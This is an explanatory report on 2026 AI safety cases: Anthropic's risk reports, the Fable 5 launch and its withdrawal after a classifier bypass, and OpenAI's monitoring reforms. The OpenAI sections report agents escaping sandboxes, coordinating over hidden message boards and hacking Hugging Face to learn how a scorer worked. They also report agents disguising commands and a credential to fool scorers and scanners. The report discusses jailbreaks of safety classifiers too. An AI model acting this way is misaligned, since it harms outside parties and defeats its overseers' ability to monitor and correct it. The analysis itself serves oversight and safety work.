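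Anthropic's reports contain most of the elements of a safety case. They have an argument, evidence and a defined scope, but no fixed objective that the argument must meet. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic publishes the reports on a regular schedule rather than with each model release, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

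Anthropic may redact a public report for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from attackers. Since July, it has had to acknowledge each redaction and try to give a brief reason. It must also show the full text to at least 200 employees. Before July, it had promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance.

An external review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic judges able to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and the redactions are so extensive that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusions. If a report covered a model with dangerous biological capabilities but none that crossed the research threshold, Anthropic could redact most of its evidence about biological safeguards without triggering a compulsory review. The trust has been able to request a review since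 April 2026, but according to Mowshowitz it did not request one for the August report.

When a compulsory review takes place, the reviewers see a version with only legally necessary redactions and have 30 days to comment publicly. The trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Separately, a third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

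In an early review, METR examined the February report's section on automated research, with access to some unpublished material. The section concluded that catastrophic risk from this source was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raises significant issues with the rigour of the argument and says the report did not adequately support that conclusion. This doesn't mean that the risk was high, but it shows that such reviews can produce the kind of public disagreement that "paper safety" lacks.

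### What the August 2026 report argues

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14, 2026. The 186-page report describes the situation as of July 15 and covers three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), only the first has a formal argument.

That argument starts from an equation. For each kind of misalignment, the expected harm is:

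- probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nothing prevents

Anthropic adds this up for misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that shows up across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. In Mowshowitz's account, the main claims that fill in the equation are these:

1. The models probably lack strong covert abilities. They are bad at reasoning without writing it down and at hiding what they do.
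2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about does little expected harm.
3. Severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, because tests and everyday use would have revealed it.
4. Severe misalignment in particular situations also does little expected harm, though Anthropic is less confident of this.
5. Monitoring and other measures would probably stop a catastrophe in most of these cases.
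6. The eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic examined, such as sabotaged safety research or a model copying itself out of the company, are a sufficient list.

The claims together would make the risk very low, but Anthropic rated it "low" to allow for uncertainty. In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the change from February's "very low" to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

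Mowshowitz accepts several of the claims but thinks the structure supports the argument less than it seems to. The equation is true by definition and helps only if someone can estimate its terms. Many later claims depend on the first, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a mistake about covert abilities would weaken several parts of the argument. He doubts the sixth claim most clearly, because preparing for eight particular dangers teaches a company little about a ninth.

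His best evidence concerns monitoring. In one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. This counts against any claim that staff would notice a misbehaving model or a human attacker.

The section on weapons disclosed a gap in safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats from its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. A year earlier, Zach Stein-Perlman had judged some companies' safeguards adequate if enabled, but wondered whether they were always enabled. The gap in Anthropic's safeguards lasted eleven months and began in the month when the company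 first relied on them.

Red teaming the classifiers would not have uncovered the gap. Finding it required comparing the list of routes to the model with those the classifiers covered. Any safety case from that period that claimed complete coverage would have been false. But the public learned of the gap from Anthropic's own report. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports and changed his mind because they reveal so much that the company might have kept private.

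### OpenAI's framework for regulators

In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties. It kept its Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most severe risks. The new framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

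OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. As in the Preparedness Framework, it gives no number for "acceptable" and doesn't promise to consult outside experts. For manipulation, it expects to rely mainly on measures such as monitoring after release, because it can learn little about influence campaigns from tests before release.

OpenAI promises to document, for each model it approves, why the risks are acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". These conditions resemble the scope of a safety case. For a model that depends on safeguards, a useful condition to list might be "a universal jailbreak goes unfixed for more than three days" or "a new product bypasses the classifiers". Staff could watch for such events, and a reviewer could later check whether they had happened.

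But OpenAI doesn't promise to publish these conditions. For models under the EU's AI Act, it will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the risks. Its examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, new uses that increase the risk, and a serious incident. It also considers updating its reports on its most capable models every six months, but regards an update as unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. That exception suits an inability argument better than a safeguard argument, because the protection around a model can get worse while the model stays the same. OpenAI would then have to rely on the first rule to catch the problem.

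### What the laws require in writing

OpenAI's framework responds mainly to California's SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and to the EU's Code of Practice. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models can sign the Code to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic's announcement names New York's RAISE Act as a third source of similar duties. As the companies and Stelling and colleagues describe them, the requirements are:

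| Rule | What the provider writes or publishes | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A public framework on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including from models it uses internally, and transparency reports on its models | Reports of critical safety incidents |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A public framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk | – |
| Code of Practice (EU) | A safety and security framework, with a public summary, and reports on individual models that it keeps up to date | The framework, which goes to the EU's AI Office |

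None of these descriptions includes a duty to produce a safety case. The Code comes closest, because OpenAI's duty to update its reports presupposes that it has stated why it accepts a model's risks. The Californian law requires a provider to describe its safeguards, but the description can leave out the argument that they are sufficient.

SB 53 gives the frameworks some force by letting California fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vague, since it is hard to prove that a company failed to do what it "may" do. Anthropic and OpenAI each now keep a compliance document for the law and a separate voluntary policy for their wider ambitions. A business that relies on one of their safeguards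 should check which document mentions it and whether the wording commits the provider to keeping it switched on.

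## June 2026: one model released with two sets of safeguards, then withdrawn

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of what the model could do in a cyberattack. Only members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that look for and fix weaknesses in important software, could use it. The group began with about 50 partners, and in early June Anthropic announced about 150 more, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The safety argument for such a release is that although the model could do serious damage, the people with access are defenders.

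Anthropic wanted to offer the same capabilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. In early June, it acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had not yet built them and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards that it called robust enough. A likely explanation is that Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but decided to launch with strong ones that it admitted were too broad.

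### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. In Fable 5, classifiers screen for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of leading AI models, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). In Anthropic's apps, the fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 was automatic, and the app notified the user. Developers using the API got a refusal by default and had to turn on the fallback or build their own.

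Most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, went to Opus 4.8. Even so, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's launch announcement.

Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of biologists access with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones.

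Anthropic (2026) reported in the system card that Fable 5 gave a harmless response to 96.9% of ordinary harmful requests and Mythos 5 to 97.1%. The difference in risk therefore comes entirely from the controls around the model (the classifiers, the fallback and the checks on who may use Mythos 5), so an attacker who completely defeats Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier has the equivalent of Mythos 5.

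### The safety case behind the launch

Anthropic didn't present its launch documents as a safety case, but they contain most of the claims that one would need.

The test results rule out an inability argument for both cyberattacks and biology. AISI found that Mythos 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it had a foothold inside, and completed one simulated attack from start to finish in six of ten attempts. In biology, Anthropic judged the model below its threshold for help with new kinds of weapon, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. The most worrying result came from an exercise in which six biologists, each working with an AI expert, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one.

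The top claim appears most clearly in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), from June 12. Anthropic argued there that its safeguards make Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. The supporting claims are roughly these:

| Claim | Evidence | Control it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 gives attackers no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 | With the classifiers on and nobody trying to evade them, it made no progress on attack tasks | Cybersecurity classifier and fallback |
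| Evading that classifier is slow and expensive | Bounties and outside testers found no universal jailbreak; an automated attacker completed 5% of simple tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 | Cybersecurity classifier |
| Fable 5 gives little help with new biological weapons | The classifier covers most biology and chemistry requests | Biology classifier and fallback |
| The fallback model is safe enough | Anthropic already offered Opus 4.8 to the public | Opus 4.8's own safeguards |
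| Anthropic will notice and stop successful attacks | It stores traffic for 30 days | Monitoring |
| Users of Mythos 5 are defenders | Anthropic chose them, in collaboration with the US government | Vetted access |
| Attackers are unlikely to steal the weights | Existing security measures, and a judgement that capable states are not prioritising theft | Weight security |

The bounty evidence is weaker than the launch announcement suggests. Anthropic cited more than 1,000 hours of testing, but according to the system card, roughly that many hours were spent in a public contest against Opus 4.8 with similar but not identical safeguards. A private contest against Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks through the API, which a real attacker could do.

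AISI attacked the launch version directly. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that worked for single questions. After about two more days it had another that sometimes allowed several steps of an attack but couldn't reliably complete a whole attack. AISI was still working on this when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned that the time taken did not measure the safeguards' strength, because it had needed to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

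Anthropic expected the classifiers to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts. The safety case therefore assumed that somebody would get through, and it depended on how Anthropic responded.

The claim about theft is the weakest. Anthropic thought a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's biological capabilities without safeguards. Stealing either Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would give a thief the same model, since the two differ only in their safeguards.

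### June 9 to June 12

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government had not objected. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs most of what followed. Times are US Eastern.

- Tuesday, June 9: Anthropic released both models. The same day, the head of AISI's red team wrote publicly of "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).
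- Thursday, June 11: In the evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, sent officials a report. Its researchers had bypassed a safeguard in Fable 5. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.
- Friday, June 12, early: Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in calls with the administration that the bypass was narrow.
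- 1 pm: The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to the company's side.
- 5:21 pm: Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department.
- About 10 pm: Users lost access.

The order required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. It covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

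The implied safety case did not address users' nationality. Anthropic already barred use from within China, but a location check can't identify a foreign citizen in the United States. The order also stopped Mythos 5, from which Anthropic had deliberately removed the cybersecurity safeguards, so its users had no need to bypass them.

### Several reasons for one order

Officials gave different reasons for the order, and a better classifier would address only some of them.

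David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the abilities of Mythos 5. In his account, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the administration wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Another official gave a different condition in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security.

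In the order itself, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a third reason, an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also relays a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. The evidence for this was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

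Fixing the bypass addresses Sacks's concern, but it does much less to protect poorly defended government networks, which the next bypass would threaten just as much, or to stop a foreign agency that opens accounts under false names.

Anthropic considered the bypass narrow and its results harmless. In Amazon's test, Fable 5 had identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents. About 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the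 restrictions. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied, in effect, that Anthropic was to blame for the restrictions because it had dismissed the problem when it could have paused the model.

Anthropic has the better evidence on the technical question, since it named the models and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, so it doesn't prove that the same technique would have failed on harder targets.

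In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that such assessments come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government may have been more concerned about who could use a model this capable than about the quality of the classifiers.

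The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department notified one company privately that it needed a licence. The rule it cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, yet the order covered every foreign national. It is doubtful that reading a model's answers counts as receiving an export, since the weights never leave the provider. A company challenged the order in court on June 23.

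### The return

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, made up of more than 100 American companies and agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). He had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, which had more safeguards, presumably because officials could check a list of names more easily than they could check a classifier.

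The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a classifier trained to block Amazon's technique. Anthropic also committed to letting officials test the model and its safeguards before it releases any model that is clearly more capable in areas relevant to national security. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks, give them the new safeguards to test, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Early testing of the safeguards is the most useful of these commitments for a safety case, because it lets people outside the company attack the safeguards before the public depends on them.

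In September, Anthropic relaxed the stricter setting to let users find software vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, though not develop exploits for them. Users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect the cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session. The change permitted much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to do in June.

### What one bypass should change

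Anthropic wrote at launch that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it wanted to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. A single bypass can make that claim less believable but can't disprove it. It would disprove a claim that nobody can get round the safeguards, but Anthropic never claimed that.

The more surprising a bypass is, the less believable it makes the claim that the safeguards are strong. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model's safeguards are weak. In this invented example, strong safeguards have an average of one minor bypass a week and one universal jailbreak a year, and weak safeguards have ten times as many of each. Then someone finds a bypass within three days of launch.

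| Type of bypass | Chance of at least one in three days if the safeguards are strong | The same if they are weak | Reviewer's new estimate that they are weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 35% | 99% | 41% |
| Universal | 0.8% | 7.9% | 71% |

A minor bypass should worry the reviewer somewhat, but strong safeguards would often have one too. A universal jailbreak so soon would mean the safeguards were probably weak. To judge this, a reviewer needs to know in advance how many bypasses of each kind the developer expects. Anthropic predicted many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, but it set this out on June 30, after the dispute.

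The effect of the bypass on Anthropic's top claim also depends entirely on what it unlocked. If weaker models on the market could do the same things, Fable 5 was still no more dangerous than they were, at least on the evidence in the Amazon report.

A planned response is the most useful of the possible answers, and here the implied case was thin. Anthropic had promised to move quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. "Quickly" is not a deadline, and the promise didn't cover narrower bypasses. The company and the government therefore had to decide by telephone, in a few hours, whether this one called for a fix, a pause or nothing. A plan agreed beforehand could have had steps such as these:

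- If weaker models can do the same: keep the service running and fix the bypass within two weeks.
- If the bypass unlocks one harmful ability that other models lack: send all related requests to the fallback within a day.
- If it is universal: send every cybersecurity request to the fallback within hours, and withdraw the model if that fails.

The episode provided some evidence about response times. Anthropic took both models offline within five hours of the order, so it can stop a deployment quickly when it has to. The new classifier was ready within 18 days. Because the model was offline, attackers could not exploit that delay, though users lost access. If the model had stayed online and attackers had had a universal jailbreak, they could have used it during those days.

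### A shared scale for severity

Anthropic and the government had no common measure of how serious a bypass was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic began drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic proposes to score each bypass on four points:

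- Capability gain: how far the bypass takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the bypass into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of it.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass counts as level 0. Otherwise, the sum of the scores determines the level. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for instance when no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it.

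Anthropic illustrates the first point with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw then, when nothing else could, would have been serious, but the same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

By this logic, Amazon's bypass was probably level 0 if Anthropic is right about the other models. To dispute that, officials would have had to name something that Fable 5 did and the other models couldn't. That argument would have been more productive than the one on June 12, because both sides could have settled it with a test.

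The scale's reliance on comparison is also its main weakness. As with the baseline in the uplift model, a competitor's poorly guarded release can lower the score without making anyone safer. The developer will often be the first to score a report, and it has a reason to score low.

Anthropic has so far attached few response deadlines to the jailbreak severity levels. It promises to start emergency measures immediately for critical jailbreaks, the most severe level, but its example is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Starting then would be late, so the lower levels need deadlines too. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which leaves open whether there was a high-severity one.

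The scale can be applied only to bypasses that someone reports. AI Frontiers describes Anthropic's reporting programme as unusually open, because researchers don't have to sign a secrecy agreement and may publish once they have agreed the timing. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity.

### Three tiers of vetted access

By November, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, organisations no longer needed to be chosen for Glasswing to get a Mythos model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs biologists to a Life Sciences Verification Program and security teams to a Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the latter's three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2 with safeguards that depend on the tier.

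| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

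Applicants for the higher tiers must provide more evidence. For Defense Access, an individual needs a government photo ID and a description of the work. A company's red team must also document its security programme and its testers' experience, and the company must attest that it runs background checks. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new application for Specialized Access. Under the October version of Anthropic's rules, existing Glasswing members move into that tier without another review for current models.

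Anthropic can enforce some of the conditions itself. On its developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses the special access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. For other conditions, such as background checks, Anthropic relies on what the applicant tells it. Some customers may use the programme without having their exchanges stored, which makes vetting them even more important.

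The claim that Mythos users are defenders has become harder to support since April, when the claim covered about 50 partners. An independent researcher with a paid plan can now apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Defense Access keeps more safeguards on than the higher tiers, so a vetting mistake does less damage there. But because the controls on Mythos 5.2 now vary by tier, evidence that the safeguards work in one tier doesn't automatically apply to another. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let a company's customers prompt the model directly. Such products would extend access to people Anthropic hasn't vetted.

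None of these checks apply to general users of Fable 5.2. If the government again barred foreign nationals from a public model, Anthropic would probably have to shut the model off for everyone, unless the company has since found a way to verify users' nationality.

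## July to December 2026: OpenAI's unmonitored runs and the safety cases that followed

Anthropic's controls on Fable and Mythos are meant to stop people from misusing a released model. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into another company's systems during an internal test, with no malicious user involved. OpenAI had monitors that might well have caught this, but it wasn't running them on that test. It has since extended its monitoring to much more of its research and published guidelines for safety cases that cover training, before a model has any users.

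### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened when the company tested how well several of its models could attack software. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. But agents began leaving each other messages on a shared internal service, reached the internet, and from July 11 broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An unreleased research model did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

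The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI noticed unusual activity in its own systems on July 19 and linked it to the break-in the next day.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They already knew how to produce the right answers but believed the scorer would check how they had got them,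 although OpenAI's version had no such check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's claims about what better monitoring would have achieved rest on the company's own analysis, because Wijk and colleagues did not set out to verify its report.

### Monitors that did not run

Before July, OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software examines a model's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. The monitoring covered many of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards) and most use of coding agents by its staff. It did not cover the evaluations that led to the break-in.

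OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had monitored the work it considered riskiest, which gave strong models access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. Sandboxed evaluations presumably looked safer because the sandbox was meant to isolate the models. OpenAI doesn't say so, but it turned out to have underestimated its models when it ranked these risks. The ranking also left the evaluations with few other safeguards once the sandbox failed.

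OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests, since they would have hidden the abilities it wanted to measure. But it could have run monitors that only watch and raise an alarm, because these wouldn't have lowered any model's score.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but during the investigation OpenAI had made the monitor better at spotting the kinds of behaviour involved, and catching a known attack in a replay is easier than catching a new one.

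An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI's timeline contains several missed chances:

- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- June 27: a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- July 5: after agents had overloaded the shared service, OpenAI took it offline and revoked their credentials. The leaders in charge didn't yet understand what the message board meant.
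- July 7: OpenAI resumed the evaluations. By the next day, agents had a new message board and internet access.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning and that OpenAI treated the problem as mostly prosaic. The missing reasoning matters most for June 27, when the on-call staff may have lacked information, lacked the authority to stop the run, or misjudged the danger. Each would need a different remedy. OpenAI had already addressed some of this criticism by writing that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents and by promising clearer rules on who can stop a run.

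Monitoring did help with another model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods and that a limited number of staff used under observation. The model bypassed its sandbox to publish results on a public website, and another time it disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because each step could look harmless on its own. OpenAI published this account on July 20, the same day it linked its unmonitored agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

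### How coverage changes the catch rate

A safety case needs an estimate of the share of all bad events that a monitor catches, including those that happen where it isn't running. Suppose a monitor runs on 80% of a company's activity and catches 95% of the bad events there. If bad events are spread evenly across the company's activity, the monitor catches 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of them. The share is lower if bad events are more common in the unmonitored activity, as the following invented figures show.

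| Share of bad events that fall within the monitored 80% of activity | Caught if the monitor is 95% effective | Caught if it is 99% effective |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.3% | 94.1% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 79.2% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 49.5% |

OpenAI tried to monitor the riskiest work first, which is sensible because it can move a company to the top row. But if the company ranks the risks wrongly, it can end up in the bottom row, where even a much better monitor hardly helps. Although a company can count how much of its activity it monitors, it can only estimate where the bad events will happen, so it has reason to monitor some of the work it considers safe to check that it is.

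These figures count what the monitor flags. If staff wrongly let a quarter of the flagged runs continue, the 76% falls to 57%.

### The monitoring system of August 2026

On August 18, OpenAI announced a monitoring system that works in stages:

1. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) that it produces.
2. Suspicious cases go to automated investigators, which use more computing power as a case advances. They examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.
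3. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern.
4. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI requires the system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools, and whenever Astra, a stronger model then in development, uses tools. These rules would have covered the July evaluations, because the research model was comparable in scale to Sol. They leave out weaker models, which is reasonable only if those models can't do much damage. The technical report describes a wider goal of covering all work in which models have tools, which OpenAI was still working towards in late August.

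The first 30-minute period starts when the system flags a concern, so it doesn't limit how long a model can misbehave undetected. If the system flagged misbehavior immediately, staff could still take up to an hour to pause the run. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took about three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face. OpenAI was also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page.

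Most of what OpenAI announced in August was a target or a rule. Its posts that month gave few measurements to go with them:

| Aspect | Target or rule | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern | – |
| Response | Pause unless staff can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | – |
| Coverage | All tool use in training and evaluation by models of Sol's capability or higher; all tool use by Astra | – |
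| Detection | Unauthorised access, data theft, destruction, attacks on safeguards | In retrospect, an alert more than a day before the breach |
| False alarms | – | – |
| Cost | – | Roughly 20% of the inference compute that OpenAI monitors |

Inference compute is the computing power needed to run a model. Using an additional fifth of that amount for monitoring is strong evidence that OpenAI takes the problem seriously, but not that the monitors work. The July post on long-running models came a little closer to showing that monitoring works. OpenAI had replayed a small set of past sessions and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases, though it gave no rates.

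The false-alarm rate also matters, because if most pages are false, the rule that staff must pause when in doubt will interrupt many runs needlessly. An auditor would want to see how many critical alerts the system raised each month, how many runs staff paused, and how often they later reversed a decision to dismiss an alert.

### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI set out its guidelines on September 28 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that companies should be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

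Bu, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three technical parts:

- Alignment: the developer checks its training data, repairs tasks that reward cheating, and tracks whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.
- Containment: several layers of security protect the sandbox and the infrastructure beneath it. Red teams keep attacking them, and the developer keeps records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter.
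- Monitoring: the system catches as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts from the July incident and found that in roughly 7% of them, agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones, always on a small scale. The disguised commands were meant to mislead the scorer, but they could also mislead a monitor that relies on the same record.

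Before a run goes ahead, another team member looks for holes in the safety case, independently assesses the risk and writes a dissent, to which the training team must reply. A group of senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then reviews the case, and each of them can veto the run. According to Phoenix's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Auditors should get enough access to check the claims. If a new problem, such as a newly discovered vulnerability, could invalidate a safety case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect immediately.

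This partly does what Feakins and colleagues wanted. The argument begins before the model is finished, and someone is assigned to attack the conclusion that everyone else hopes to reach. But that person is still an OpenAI employee. Vetoes also help little if everyone who holds one shares a mistaken belief, and in early July the leaders in charge all failed to see how serious the agents' communication was.

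The automatic pause would not have helped on June 27 either, because staff acknowledged the alert, investigated it, and let the evaluation continue. The August rule requires staff to pause unless they can show that an alarm is false. It addresses that failure better, provided that the system gives such an alert its highest priority.

The guidelines would also make safety cases available to internal overseers, including OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says this committee supposedly has the power to halt a release and calls the July incident the most significant test yet of that arrangement. The committee can better use that power if it can read the dissent as well as the safety case. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

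### Offline training and a way to stop runs

Phoenix also reported in late September that OpenAI had paused training of its newest models, after a growing number of reports that agents had gained access to sensitive areas and behaved unexpectedly. On October 23, OpenAI described stronger containment in *Securing our frontier model training environment* and explained how frontier training would resume. The company had built offline environments for training and evaluation. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training.

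OpenAI then used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. They found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is much better for a red team to find such weaknesses than for a model in training to find them, but finding them doesn't show that the containment holds. To show that it does, a safety case would need to report how long the red team kept searching after the repairs and whether the models could still escape.

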